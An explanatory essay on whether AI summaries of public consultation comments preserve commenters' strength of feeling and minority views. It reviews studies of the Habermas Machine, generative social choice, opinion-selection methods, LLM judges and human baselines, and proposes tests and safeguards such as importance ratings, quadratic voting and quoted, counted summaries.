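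Those problems are good reasons not to let ratings alone decide the winner, but weaker reasons to leave the ratings out of the output. An organiser could choose draft A by ranking and still report that two of the five strongly disagreed with it.

### What happened to minority critiques

Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, this increase moves the group statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

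According to the researchers, the first winning draft appeals to the majority, people in the minority object in writing, and the revision responds to their objections. This is encouraging for Ruth, because she can explain in her own words that a draft understates what she would lose. In a docket, she has no such chance after the agency's staff have summarised her letter.

However, the measure only tracks a statement's position on the line. "Some of us want the flights badly, and others would have to leave their homes" and "we have mixed feelings about night flights" are both near the middle, but only the first preserves intensity. The analysis also didn't compare strongly worded critiques with mild ones, so it can't show whether the machine gave more weight to people who had more at stake.

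Other results are reasons for caution. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators', but their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. When participants chose the best expression of their current opinion, they picked what they had originally written over the final group statement a third of the time. Those may have been the people with the strongest feelings, or the ones who wrote well.

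### Scaling up from five people

An agency would want to use such a system with far more than five people. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements. Anyone who accepts "night flights would drive families out of their homes, so they must stop" also accepts "the effect on families matters", but many people accept only the second. The vaguer statement therefore always has at least as many supporters, so choosing statements only by their support never favours the specific one.

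They propose dividing people into small groups and merging the groups' statements in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters' statements into one. Ruth's reason would have to survive all three rounds. If a rare reason had an even chance of surviving each round, it would reach the final statement one time in eight. But anyone could read the statements at every level and see where her reason disappeared, which is impossible when a model summarizes a thousand opinions in one step.

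Communicating with participants privately also has mixed effects on strength of feeling. People who never meet may be more willing to write what they really think, but neither the mediator nor the other participants can hear a voice crack. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM reply to the 2024 study, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

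### Generative social choice and balanced representation

A list of several statements doesn't have to fit Ruth's and the flower importer's views into one sentence. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) combines language models with voting theory to produce such a list. The models can write new statements and predict who would agree with them, and voting theory can guarantee that the final list represents people fairly.

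Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* people need a list of *k* statements. The list passes if there is a way to assign each person to one statement so that

- every statement has the same number of people, *n*/*k* (rounded up or down), and
- no group of *n*/*k* or more people all approve of some statement while every one of them is stuck with a statement they don't approve of.

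Justified representation, an older and weaker condition, requires only that in every group of *n*/*k* or more people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of something on the list. It does not assign people to statements.

Suppose 100 people discuss the night flights and the list has room for five statements, so each should stand for 20 people. Forty people want the flights and approve only of statements about trade. Another 40 approve only of statements about noise. The remaining 20, who would have to move, also approve of the noise statements but agree much more strongly with "we would have to leave our homes". There are at least five slightly different statements about noise and several about trade.

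| How the organiser picks five statements | Trade | Noise | Leaving home | People who approve of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 0 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Justified representation | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced, with yes-or-no approval | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced, with degrees of agreement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 60 of 100 people approve only statements about the noise from flights, while the other 40 want the flights and approve only statements about trade. A list of the five most popular statements would then be entirely about noise. Including one trade statement satisfies justified representation but gives 40% of the people one fifth of the list. Balance requires a second trade statement, because each statement represents 20 people, and otherwise 20 supporters of the flights would be represented by statements about noise.

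A list may pass the yes-or-no version of the test and still leave out the families who would have to move, because they approve of the noise statements and the organiser can assign them to one. Fish and colleagues' original definition allows degrees of agreement. Under it, a list fails if some group of 20 people could all agree with a single statement to at least a given level, but all agree less than that with the statements assigned to them. The 20 families strongly agree that they would have to leave home and only somewhat agree about the noise, so a list with only trade and noise statements fails.

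This is a good way to use intensity because it never adds one person's feelings to another's. But it requires everyone to use the same scale in roughly the same way, and it protects only groups that are large enough. Ruth and the nine people like her were ten of 310 opponents, so the organiser would need a list of at least 31 statements to guarantee them anything.

### Comparing ways to pick statements

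*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) tested several selection methods on real conversations about the right to protest. The data came from Remesh, a platform on which people write opinions and vote on a few of other people's. Software predicted the missing votes. The samples were representative of the US public, with 105 to 307 participants per question.

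One method picked the most approved opinions. Another, bridging, scored each opinion by its lowest approval rate in any political group. In the airport table, bridging would give "let cargo planes land all night" a score of 6%, from the group of 18, and the statement about quieter aircraft 71%. Other methods were designed for variety, or for justified or balanced representation. The researchers' own method, DiverseBJR, is designed for balance while avoiding opinions that the same people support.

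No method was best at everything. When the list had only two or three opinions, DiverseBJR usually left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of. Picking the most approved opinions did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, because those opinions tended to please the same people. Bridging did better but generally represented fewer people than the methods designed for representation. It also requires data on everyone's political leanings.

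These results come mainly from two questions. On the other four, almost any five opinions satisfied nearly everyone, so a clever method could add little. The balanced methods also only approximated the guarantee. Hafid and colleagues define it more strictly than in the airport example, requiring someone in each large group to be matched with the exact opinion the group shares. A short list often can't meet that condition, because far more than five opinions may each have enough supporters.

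Every method in the study selects opinions in the commenters' own words, which is a clear advantage for conveying strength of feeling. If Ruth's comment makes the list, readers see her plea as she wrote it. But intensity plays no part in deciding whether it does. When the researchers repeated the tests on the citizens' assembly data from the Habermas Machine experiment, they converted ratings on a seven-point scale to yes or no. "Somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" both became 1, and "neutral" and "strongly disagree" both became 0. Researchers could directly test how much this matters by running a graded version of balanced representation on the same data and comparing the lists.

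### Bridging statements among simulated lawmakers

Another study adapted the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and critiques to simulated politicians. As part of the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues built a language-model agent for each of 138 Swiss lawmakers, using votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023. Each party's agents then worked on a shared statement about each of up to 12 proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

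A mediator model wrote four drafts at a time. Each agent commented on every draft, and software converted the agent's overall verdict on each one into a rating from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest average rating went forward, and the feedback on it shaped the next four drafts. The process ran for five rounds. Because it used average ratings, strong objections counted for more than mild ones, unlike in the Habermas Machine.

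The researchers divided each party into factions by voting record and counted a faction as covered if its agents' average rating was at least 3.75. The drafts covered a reliably larger share of factions than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 comparisons. The results were strongest for parties in the centre and on the left (10 of 12 for the Social Democrats) and weaker for socially conservative parties (3 of 7 for the Evangelical People's Party).

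The comparison is biased towards the drafts because the same agents that rated the final statements had spent five rounds explaining how to improve them. The press releases had no such help and had a different purpose, since a party usually wants to look united. It's also unclear how well the agents represent the politicians. When the researchers rated press releases again using lawmakers' actual speeches, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

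An average can also hide one very unhappy member. If four agents in a faction rate a statement 4.2 and the fifth rates it 2, the average is 3.76 and the faction counts as covered. Gudiño-Rosero also raises the broader problem that a statement can mention every faction's concerns and still hide their disagreement. The draft for one centrist party on a proposed climate fund covered public debt, taxes, local autonomy and household costs, then concluded, as if the party were united, that "we cannot support it". A voter would learn more about the party's reasons from the draft than from its press release, but would not learn whether any of its lawmakers had been tempted to vote yes. The thesis recommends that future statements report the points of disagreement explicitly.

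### The dispute over common ground

Supporters of these tools point out that people have to agree on something before they can act together. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, base their case for AI-assisted deliberation partly on evidence that people who discuss an issue in a structured setting become better informed and more willing to accept outcomes they dislike. On this view, good deliberation changes disagreement without suppressing it. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to preserve minority perspectives in a machine-written synthesis.

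*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections to making agreement the target. Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine named after him that optimises for consensus may work against his theory. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that the creators of Polis, in offering software to save democracy, also promote a particular idea of what democracy is.

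The Habermas Machine's designers reply that common ground need not be a single opinion. A group can endorse a statement saying that its members agree on one point and disagree on another, and people may accept it because it describes the dispute fairly. This is a good answer in principle, but the machine selects statements by predicted preference, so it may choose a draft that leaves the dispute out over one that describes it honestly. The experiments did not measure how often it selected the honest description.

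The objection applies less to Polis. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis's map of disagreement with the Habermas Machine's single statement. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says organisers usually pass on both the consensus statements and the divisive ones for further discussion, and warns in its guide of "engineering false consensus". An organiser who published only the statements with the highest group-informed consensus would create a false consensus from the same data.

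How serious the critics' worry is depends largely on how the statement is used. If the residents and the airport are negotiating over noise limits, they need a text that both sides can sign, and Ruth can refuse to sign it. If the same text replaces the comments in a regulator's file, it could do real harm. The objection that the group dropped to reach agreement may be the one the agency has a legal duty to answer, and the official would have no reason to look for it.

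## How to test whether a summary keeps strength of feeling

An official who has only the summary can't tell whether it softened Ruth's plea, so somebody has to compare the summary with the comments. Agencies and researchers already check summaries in several ways, but a summary can pass all of these checks and still lose most of the commenters' strength of feeling.

### What the common measures miss

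The earlier docket of 100 people has 70 mild supporters at +1 and 30 strong opponents at −4. In this example, the software sorts the comments without mistakes, but the summary describes the opponents as having "some concerns", and an official who reads it places them at −1.

| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stance accuracy | Whether each commenter is on the right side | 100 out of 100 |
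| Theme F1 | Whether each comment has the right themes | 1, a perfect score |
| Coverage | Whether each comment is close in meaning to a sentence of the summary | Probably almost unchanged |
| Factual check | Whether the comments support each sentence of the summary | Every sentence passes |

Factual checks miss lost strength of feeling because they look for claims that go beyond the source. For the browser study, Xia and colleagues had a language model split each news summary into sentences and mark each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. On average, only 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article. "Some residents expressed concerns about noise" would count as supported by Ruth's letter, because pleading with a regulator also expresses concern.

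Sentiment labels detect softening only when it crosses a boundary between categories. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) counted how often summaries changed a text's framing between positive, neutral and negative. With Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries from Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo, and in 21.2% from the small model Phi-3-mini. These models are old, but the labels have the same limitation with any model. A plea and a grumble are both negative, so the label might not change when a summary softens a comment from −4 to −1 on a sentiment scale.

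*Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity* (2023) reported that summaries with a higher overall similarity to the source opinions did not necessarily cover a wider range of them. Strength of feeling, like diversity of opinion, needs to be tested separately from overall similarity.

### Measuring the loss as a distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance gives the loss a size. It is the smallest average distance that people would have to move along a scale to turn one distribution into another. Picture the 100 commenters as counters on a line from −5 to +5. To get from the comments to the official's impression, leave the 70 supporters where they are and slide the 30 opponents three points towards zero:

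0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points.

Mahajan's audit of the Canadian summaries used a related distance between embeddings, whereas this one is between levels of feeling.

The average feeling also shifts by 0.9 in this example, from −0.5 to +0.4, because all the movement is in one direction. But the average can stay the same when both sides lose strength. If 50 people are at +4 and 50 at −4, and a bland summary makes them sound like +1 and −1, the average is zero before and after, while the Wasserstein distance is 3.

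The distance has two weaknesses. It can be tiny when a summary understates the feelings of only a small group. If ten of 310 opponents feel as Ruth does, and a reader places them at −1 instead of −4, the distance for the whole group is only about 0.1 (30/310). Researchers should also report the distance for the people with the strongest feelings, which would be 3 here. The distance also ignores who feels what, so it would be zero if readers learned that ten people were desperate but wrongly thought the reason was parking. Calculating it separately for each reason would reveal the mistake.

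### Rewriting the comments

One way to test for intensity is to change how strongly the commenters express themselves and see whether the summary changes too. Researchers would follow these steps:

1. Write a milder and a stronger version of each comment, with the same stance and the same reason.
2. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to confirm that the versions differ in strength and in nothing else that matters.
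3. Have the same model summarise the mild docket and the strong docket several times each, with the same prompt.
4. Ask readers to estimate the commenters' feelings from each summary.

Suppose people who read the comments place the opponents at −1 in the mild docket and −4 in the strong one, a difference of 3. If people who read only the summaries place them at −1 and −1.6, the difference is 0.6, so the summaries have kept a fifth of it. The repeated runs matter because a model words its summary a little differently each time. If the ratings for the two dockets differ no more than the ratings for two summaries of the same docket, the difference would be noise.

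The rewriters should change tone and stakes separately. A version of Ruth's letter that opens with "I'd rather you didn't" and keeps every fact is milder only in tone. A version that ends with "we might think about moving" lowers the stakes. An official could manage with a summary that loses the difference in tone, but losing the difference in stakes would hide what the decision might do to the family.

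*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) provides a model for rewriting comments to vary their emotional intensity. For each pair of arguments, the researchers lowered the emotional intensity of one, raised that of the other, or did both, then checked whether this changed which one was more convincing, but they did not summarise the arguments. Kim and colleagues used real public comments, but kept the text the same and changed the author's identity. Nobody appears to have varied the strength of comments and measured the effect on a summary, so this test is still a proposal.

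### Asking readers and commenters

The most direct test is to give people the summary, 100 counters and the scale, and ask them to place the counters to show how the commenters felt. A second group does the same after reading the comments, or a random sample if the docket is large. The distance between the two groups' answers is an estimate of what the summary lost. A third group should read the comments too, because readers disagree even about the originals. A distance of 0.9 for the summary would be alarming if the two groups of comment readers differed by 0.1, but much less so if they differed by 0.8.

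Two published papers use parts of this test, but neither method recovers strength of feeling. *SelfReflect* (2025) automates it for a different problem, checking whether a model can describe its own uncertainty about an answer. A language model splits the description into separate statements with probabilities that add up to 1, and software measures how far these are from answers the model actually gave. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reconstructs each speaker's contribution from the summary of a debate to find out whose contributions were left out or misattributed.

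The closest experiment with human readers comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100 and wrote a paragraph about each. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, bullet points or own paragraph, and the person could edit the result. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved.

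On 100-point scales, AI assistance made writers seem 3.7 points less angry, but 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Someone who measured only anger would have concluded that AI softened what people wrote, even though it made their opinions seem more extreme. To measure preference intensity, researchers have to ask readers how much the writer cares about the outcome, because asking how emotional the text sounds could give the wrong answer.

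Assistance also made the writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained only 2.6. The standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. If the same happened to strength of feeling, Dale's letter could become more forceful and therefore harder to tell apart from Ruth's, even if nobody softened hers.

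Röttger and colleagues also had the writers answer, about themselves, some of the same questions that readers answered about them, and found that AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate. This is the third kind of test, a comparison with the commenters' own ratings, but they used it on single paragraphs rather than on a summary of many people's views.

For a docket, self-ratings would show where strength of feeling is lost. Suppose Ruth rates her own feeling at −4, readers of her letter place her at −3, and readers of the summary place people like her at −1. One point was lost when she wrote the letter and two when the model summarised it. People can exaggerate their ratings, but volunteers in an experiment have less reason to than commenters who hope to change a rule. As with the other two tests, nobody seems to have published a version for summaries of public comments.

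### Four models and 1,260 comments

All of these tests need a reliable reading of the comments. Najera and colleagues show that this is hard to get even for commenters' reasons, which are easier to identify than their feelings. They had four models label all 1,260 comments on the food-assistance rule, using five prompts that asked for the same information in different words. For each comment, the model gave the stance, the main argument in one or two words, a one-sentence explanation, the type of submitter and a confidence rating. The models later repeated the task with a list of 17 arguments that nutrition researchers had drawn up in an earlier study of the same docket.

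| Model | Stance accuracy, own themes | Average number of themes, own words | Theme accuracy, experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 41% |

The model with the highest stance accuracy had the lowest theme accuracy. It beat the runner-up on stance by only about two of the 150 hand-labelled comments, which would give an agency very little evidence for choosing it.

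The choice of model also affected the labels more than the wording of the prompt did. The researchers measured the overlap between two runs as the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels across both runs. Overlap averaged 0.13 between different prompts on the same model and 0.03 between different models. Both figures are very low because only identical labels counted as shared.

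To find the comments on which the models disagreed, the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings and took each model's most frequent choice as its vote. They then sorted the comments into four types.

| Type | How the four models voted | Own words | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | They chose two themes between them | 13.9% | 49.0% |
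| Deep theme disagreement | They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The experts' list made the models look far more consistent, partly because it gave them fewer options. Each model had to pick the one category that best fitted the comment's main point. Without the list, four models might label Ruth's letter "epilepsy", "sleep", "relocation" and "aircraft noise". If the list offered only "noise" and "health", they could give at most two different labels, though the letter would still contain all four concerns. Even with the list, the models reached no consensus on 70% of the comments. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it.

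That is right for comments with several reasons, but some of the disagreement was only about wording. One comment classed as a deep disagreement had labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Exception", "Access" and "Food Access", which a list should merge. Also, 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine form letters, so the labels for nine texts had a large effect on the percentages. The 78.3% figure probably overstates how often the models' labels for a comment differed in meaning.

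A smaller study examined what happens when labellers see one another's answers. The researchers chose 40 comments, ten of each type, which a human annotator and the four models labelled independently. Each model then saw all four models' labels and could revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini each revised nine labels, always to an idea that another model had already proposed. Mistral and Llama each revised 17. The annotator revised 21, and nine of those introduced an idea that was not in any first-round label. For example, a trainee dietitian had written that millions of families could not afford or reach healthy food. The models' labels were about access, nutrition and food insecurity, while the annotator settled on better health for the whole population.

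This supports having a person read the comments on which the models disagree, but one annotator can't show how people in general would respond. The counts also depend on which labels the researchers treated as equivalent. Llama introduced a new idea for 20 of the 40 comments when software alone grouped the labels, but for only 12 after the researchers merged more groups by hand.

The study did not test for intensity. In one of its examples, a commenter wrote "I strongly support this rule" and called it "monumentally important" for areas with little fresh food. In the first round, all four models and the annotator chose labels about access to healthy food. The labels were accurate, but none recorded how strongly the person felt. The models' confidence rating didn't record it either, because the prompt defined confidence as how clearly the text supported the labels.

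Researchers could extend the method by asking each model to rate how much the commenter cares. A person could then read the comments where the ratings differed most.

### Language models as judges

Because human readers are slow and expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), for instance, uses a judge to score summaries of reviews from 0 to 10 on several qualities, including whether opinions keep their polarity and stance. A question about strength of feeling would be easy to add, but it is hard to know whether the judge's score would match a person's.

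In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, off-the-shelf models agreed only weakly with human raters when both graded the same deliberation summaries under the same instructions. The correlation between their scores never exceeded 0.4, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relationship. It was about 0.30 to 0.35 for how well a summary represented the rater's opinion. Giving GPT-5 five worked examples raised the correlation on representation to 0.42, but left its correlation on informativeness at about 0.12.

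LLM judges did much better with product reviews. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, using older models. The seven qualities rated included fluency and coherence, which a judge can assess from the text alone. Whether a summary represents a commenter depends on what matters to that person, so good results on reviews are weak evidence that a judge could detect when a summary has softened a plea.

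The deliberation researchers therefore trained DeliberationJudge, the evaluator that produced their scores for minority opinions. They recruited 4,500 people, each of whom wrote an opinion, rated one summary from 1 to 5 on the four qualities, and compared it with a second summary. The researchers rescaled the comparison scores to run from −1 to 7, left the ratings at 1 to 5, and then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 3,600 people's answers to predict the scores from the question, the person's opinion and the summary. They tested it on the other 900 people's answers.

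DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the LLM judges took more than eight seconds. But its scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings (0.48 squared is about 0.23). The correlations for the four separate qualities were slightly lower, averaging about 0.45.

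Some of the remaining variation may be the raters' inconsistency. Each answer came from one person, so the researchers could not measure how closely two people with the same opinion would agree. If their ratings correlated at 0.5, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (√0.5). The 0.48 might therefore be better than it looks, but confirming this would require repeated ratings.

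DeliberationJudge's poor performance on new subjects is a more serious problem. When the researchers collected new opinions and ratings on school phone bans and flexible working, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the same data did no better, with correlations between about 0 and 0.16. Nearly every docket is a new subject for a judge model, so an agency would have to collect human ratings for each one before relying on the scores.

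A weak judge can still give useful averages over thousands of ratings, as long as its errors don't favour one system. The researchers checked this by comparing how people and DeliberationJudge ranked five summarising models. The rank correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.60 for representativeness. With only five models, a random ranking would have a correlation of at least 0.60 with people's ranking about 17.5% of the time.

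DeliberationJudge also had no specific training on intensity, because no rater answered a question about it. The models had not summarised the raters' own opinions either, so a rater who felt desperate might have given a summary a low score for representativeness because none of the people whose opinions it summarised felt that way.

Training a judge on ratings from more readers per text might improve it. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on average ratings from about ten readers per paragraph. On new paragraphs, its predictions of the writer's apparent stance were off by an average of 6.15 points out of 100. A similar model could learn to predict how much a writer seems to care, but this result doesn't show that it would work on unfamiliar subjects or on summaries of many people's views.

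The models tested as judges of deliberation summaries are all old now, and current models may agree with people more closely. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should first compare its scores with those of human readers on the docket being summarized.

### Comparing AI with people

A test of AI summaries should also score summaries written by people, because people soften comments too. Without that comparison, even a perfect measure of lost feeling would not show that AI was at fault. If a language model's summary of the 100 comments were 0.9 points from the truth and a staff member's were 0.8, going back to staff would improve accuracy very little. If the staff member's were 0.2 points off, that would be a strong reason not to use the model. Most studies lack this comparison. The deliberation experiment, for example, scored 18 language models but no human summaries.

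Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), compared AI summaries with ones written by its staff. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, Amazon Web Services ran the trial in January and February 2024, using Meta's Llama2-70B to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff did the same task with identical instructions (Riotact, 2024). The staff's summaries scored higher on every criterion.

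Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that the AI scored 47% overall. Reviewers found that its summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context. Of these, emphasis is the closest to intensity. But the instructions concentrated on references to ASIC, and finding those in long documents was one of the staff's biggest advantages over the AI. The model was also far weaker than today's. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how current models would perform, though it is a good template for a new comparison.

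*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), a more recent comparison from medicine, found a much smaller gap. Specialists' summaries of research slightly outperformed those of three language models, and one of the models, Claude Sonnet, did about as well as the specialists. Medical papers contain little strong feeling, so this result can't be generalized to public comments.

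A human baseline can also change how researchers interpret an AI result. Essays revised by language models contained 37% to 54% more positive wording and 24% to 38% more negative wording. Abdulhai and colleagues could attribute these increases to the models only because people's own revisions had hardly changed the amount of emotional wording.

For public comments, several experienced staff and several models should summarise the same docket with the same instructions and word limit. Staff should also produce a third set of summaries by editing a model's draft, since many agencies would use the technology that way. Readers would then estimate the commenters' feelings from each summary without being told who wrote it. They may still guess. Reviewers in the medical study picked out the specialist's summary 64% of the time, and three of the five reviewers in the ASIC trial guessed that they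 were reading AI output. Researchers should therefore record the readers' guesses and check whether those guesses affected the estimates.

The safest way to get human summaries is to commission new ones, on a docket that has just closed, from people who agree not to use AI. It would probably cost less to use the summaries of the main comments that agencies publish with their final rules, but a language model may have seen those in training, and staff may have used AI to prepare the more recent ones.

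## Safeguards for strong and minority views

Tests can show an agency what a summary has lost. The agency can also prevent some of the loss, starting with the questions it asks the public.

### Asking people how much they care

The easiest safeguard is to ask an extra question or two. After asking whether people support the night flights, the airport regulator could ask how much the decision matters to them, from 0 to 10, and what they would do if the flights began. The rating would add a missing column to the table of themes, showing how much each person cares. The second question invites people to describe what they stand to lose, which AI summaries probably preserve better than angry words.

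The survey comparison by Cavaillé and colleagues supports the rating, since asking about personal importance helped identify who would act on their opinions. But those respondents had little reason to exaggerate. Dale can tick 10 as easily as Ruth can, and may do so once he learns that high ratings attract attention.

Quadratic voting, the method behind the vote budgets in that survey, makes a strong answer cost something. Because *n* votes cost *n*² credits, the fifth vote on a proposal costs 9 credits (25 − 16) and the ninth costs 17 (81 − 64). Suppose the airport consults on four proposals at once:

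| | Night flights | Bus link | Car park | New terminal | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 votes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100 |
| Dale, honestly | 5 votes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 100 |
| Dale, exaggerating | 9 votes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100 |

To match Ruth's nine votes on the flights, Dale has to give up eight votes on the other proposals. If every vote cost one credit, people would do best to put all 100 on whatever they cared about most, and a slight preference would look like desperation. With squared costs, if a vote on proposal *i* is worth *v*ᵢ to someone, the number of votes that gives them the most value for 100 credits is

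*x*ᵢ = 10*v*ᵢ / √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + *v*₄²).

They then vote on each proposal in proportion to how much it matters to them, provided they expect a vote to have the same influence on every proposal.

The budget shows how one person's concerns compare with each other but not with a neighbour's, because someone who barely cares about any of the four proposals still has 100 credits. The method also fails for a single proposal, because everyone can put ten votes on it without giving anything up. A regulator could split a rule into parts, such as landing hours, noise limits and compensation, but the choice of parts would limit what people could express.

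Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to fake accounts. Twenty votes on one proposal would take one person 400 credits, but someone with two accounts can cast ten from each and stay within each account's budget. Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists verified email addresses and user accounts among the possible defences, and describes a direct trade-off between access and assurance. Quadratic voting therefore suits a council with a list of projects and registered participants better than an open docket.

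Neither method corrects for who responds. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments about a gun rule in which participants were sorted by their engagement with the issue. In the larger experiment, the most engaged group averaged 4.03 out of 5 for intention to use Regulations.gov, and the least engaged averaged 2.33.

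Suppose the night flights would badly hurt 200 of a town's 10,000 residents. If half of them respond, along with 1% of everyone else, the regulator gets 100 desperate responses and 98 mild ones. The ratings would make it look as if half the town were desperate, when the true figure is 2%. The regulator could put the same questions to a random sample of residents and report the two sets of answers separately. A sample of 500 would include only about ten badly affected people, so the regulator would use it to estimate how common such hardship is and rely on the docket for the details. Each consultation that needs this check would require its own survey.

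### Choosing what people read

During analysis, the agency should record the size of each form-letter campaign and keep any personal additions. This takes little extra work, because the software has to find the copies anyway. Officials at six federal agencies told Jensen that political appointees and elected officials want to know the numbers, so staff should have separate counts of senders and distinct letters ready.

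People can read every comment in most dockets. But reading 20,000 distinct comments at two minutes each would take 667 hours, so in a docket of that size software has to help choose which ones people read. It can flag comments that are unlike the rest, that describe a personal loss or that models disagree about, and a person can then read the originals. This mainly protects minority views, though a person who reads Ruth's letter will also notice how strongly she feels.

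Sending comments to a person when models disagree will save little time unless disagreement is defined narrowly. Even with the experts' list, the four models that labelled the food-assistance comments disagreed about the themes of most comments, but they disagreed about the stance of only about 110.

Suppose 40 of the 20,000 comments describe a hardship like Ruth's, and staff can read 2,000. A random 2,000 would include about four of them. If software chooses the 2,000 and catches 70% of the hardships, staff will read 28. The 70% is invented, and an agency would have to measure its own rate. A spot check of the unread comments would not measure it reliably, because a random 500 of those 18,000 would contain none of the 12 missed hardships about 71% of the time. A better test would be to add 20 invented hardship letters to a test copy of the docket and count how many the software flags.

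Other staff use AI only to find comments. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson) draws on 26 interviews with people at federal agencies and at state agencies in Oregon and Washington. One interviewee described AI as a kind of "indexing tool" that shows where to look, and did not rely on it to report what the letters contained. Others had tried using chatbots to summarise comments from one type of organisation, all the comments on one topic, or a group's main points before a meeting.

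An index protects intensity well because the official reads the commenter's own words. At the airport, an official could ask for every letter about a child's health and find Ruth's. The official can confirm at a glance that each result is relevant, but can't see which letters the search missed and has to know what to ask for. Someone who thinks of night flights as a noise problem won't search for seizures. An index therefore works best alongside a list of themes that software compiles from every comment. The interviews show that some staff find this approach useful, but the interviews don't measure how many relevant letters it finds.

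### Writing the summary

An earlier example reduced several letters to "some residents expressed concerns about noise at night". With counts, a quotation and a link, the regulator's summary might read:

> Of 310 residents who object to the noise, 300 call it an annoyance and ten describe harm to health. Four of the ten say they would have to move. One, whose son has epilepsy, writes that "a broken night brings on his seizures" (comment 147).

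This version is more than twice as long as the original sentence, but it no longer describes all 310 people with one mild verb. If the regulator collected importance ratings, it should publish the whole distribution. Suppose the 300 rate the issue at 3 and the ten rate it at 10. The average is 3.2, barely above the 3.0 without the ten. A bar chart would show the ten as a separate group.

Readers may mistake comment counts for the results of a vote, so the summary should state that the figures describe the people who commented, not the general public.

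A direct quotation keeps the force of the original comment, but the summariser may choose an unrepresentative one. A vivid letter may leave the impression that hundreds of families would have to move, so the number who share the experience belongs beside the quotation. Quoting can also compromise privacy. In a small town, "a family under the flight path whose son has epilepsy" may identify Ruth to her neighbours, and she might not want to be identifiable in a widely read report even if her letter is already online.

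A comment number beside each summary sentence lets an official open the original letter and judge its force. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) noted that software could already trace information in a summary back to the original comments. Ordinary code should attach the numbers, because a language model can make up a reference. Like factual checks, these links protect against invented claims better than against softened ones. They also can't reveal a view missing from the summary, because there is no sentence to link from. A reverse list, showing which sentence covers each comment, would help more because staff could read the comments that no sentence covers.

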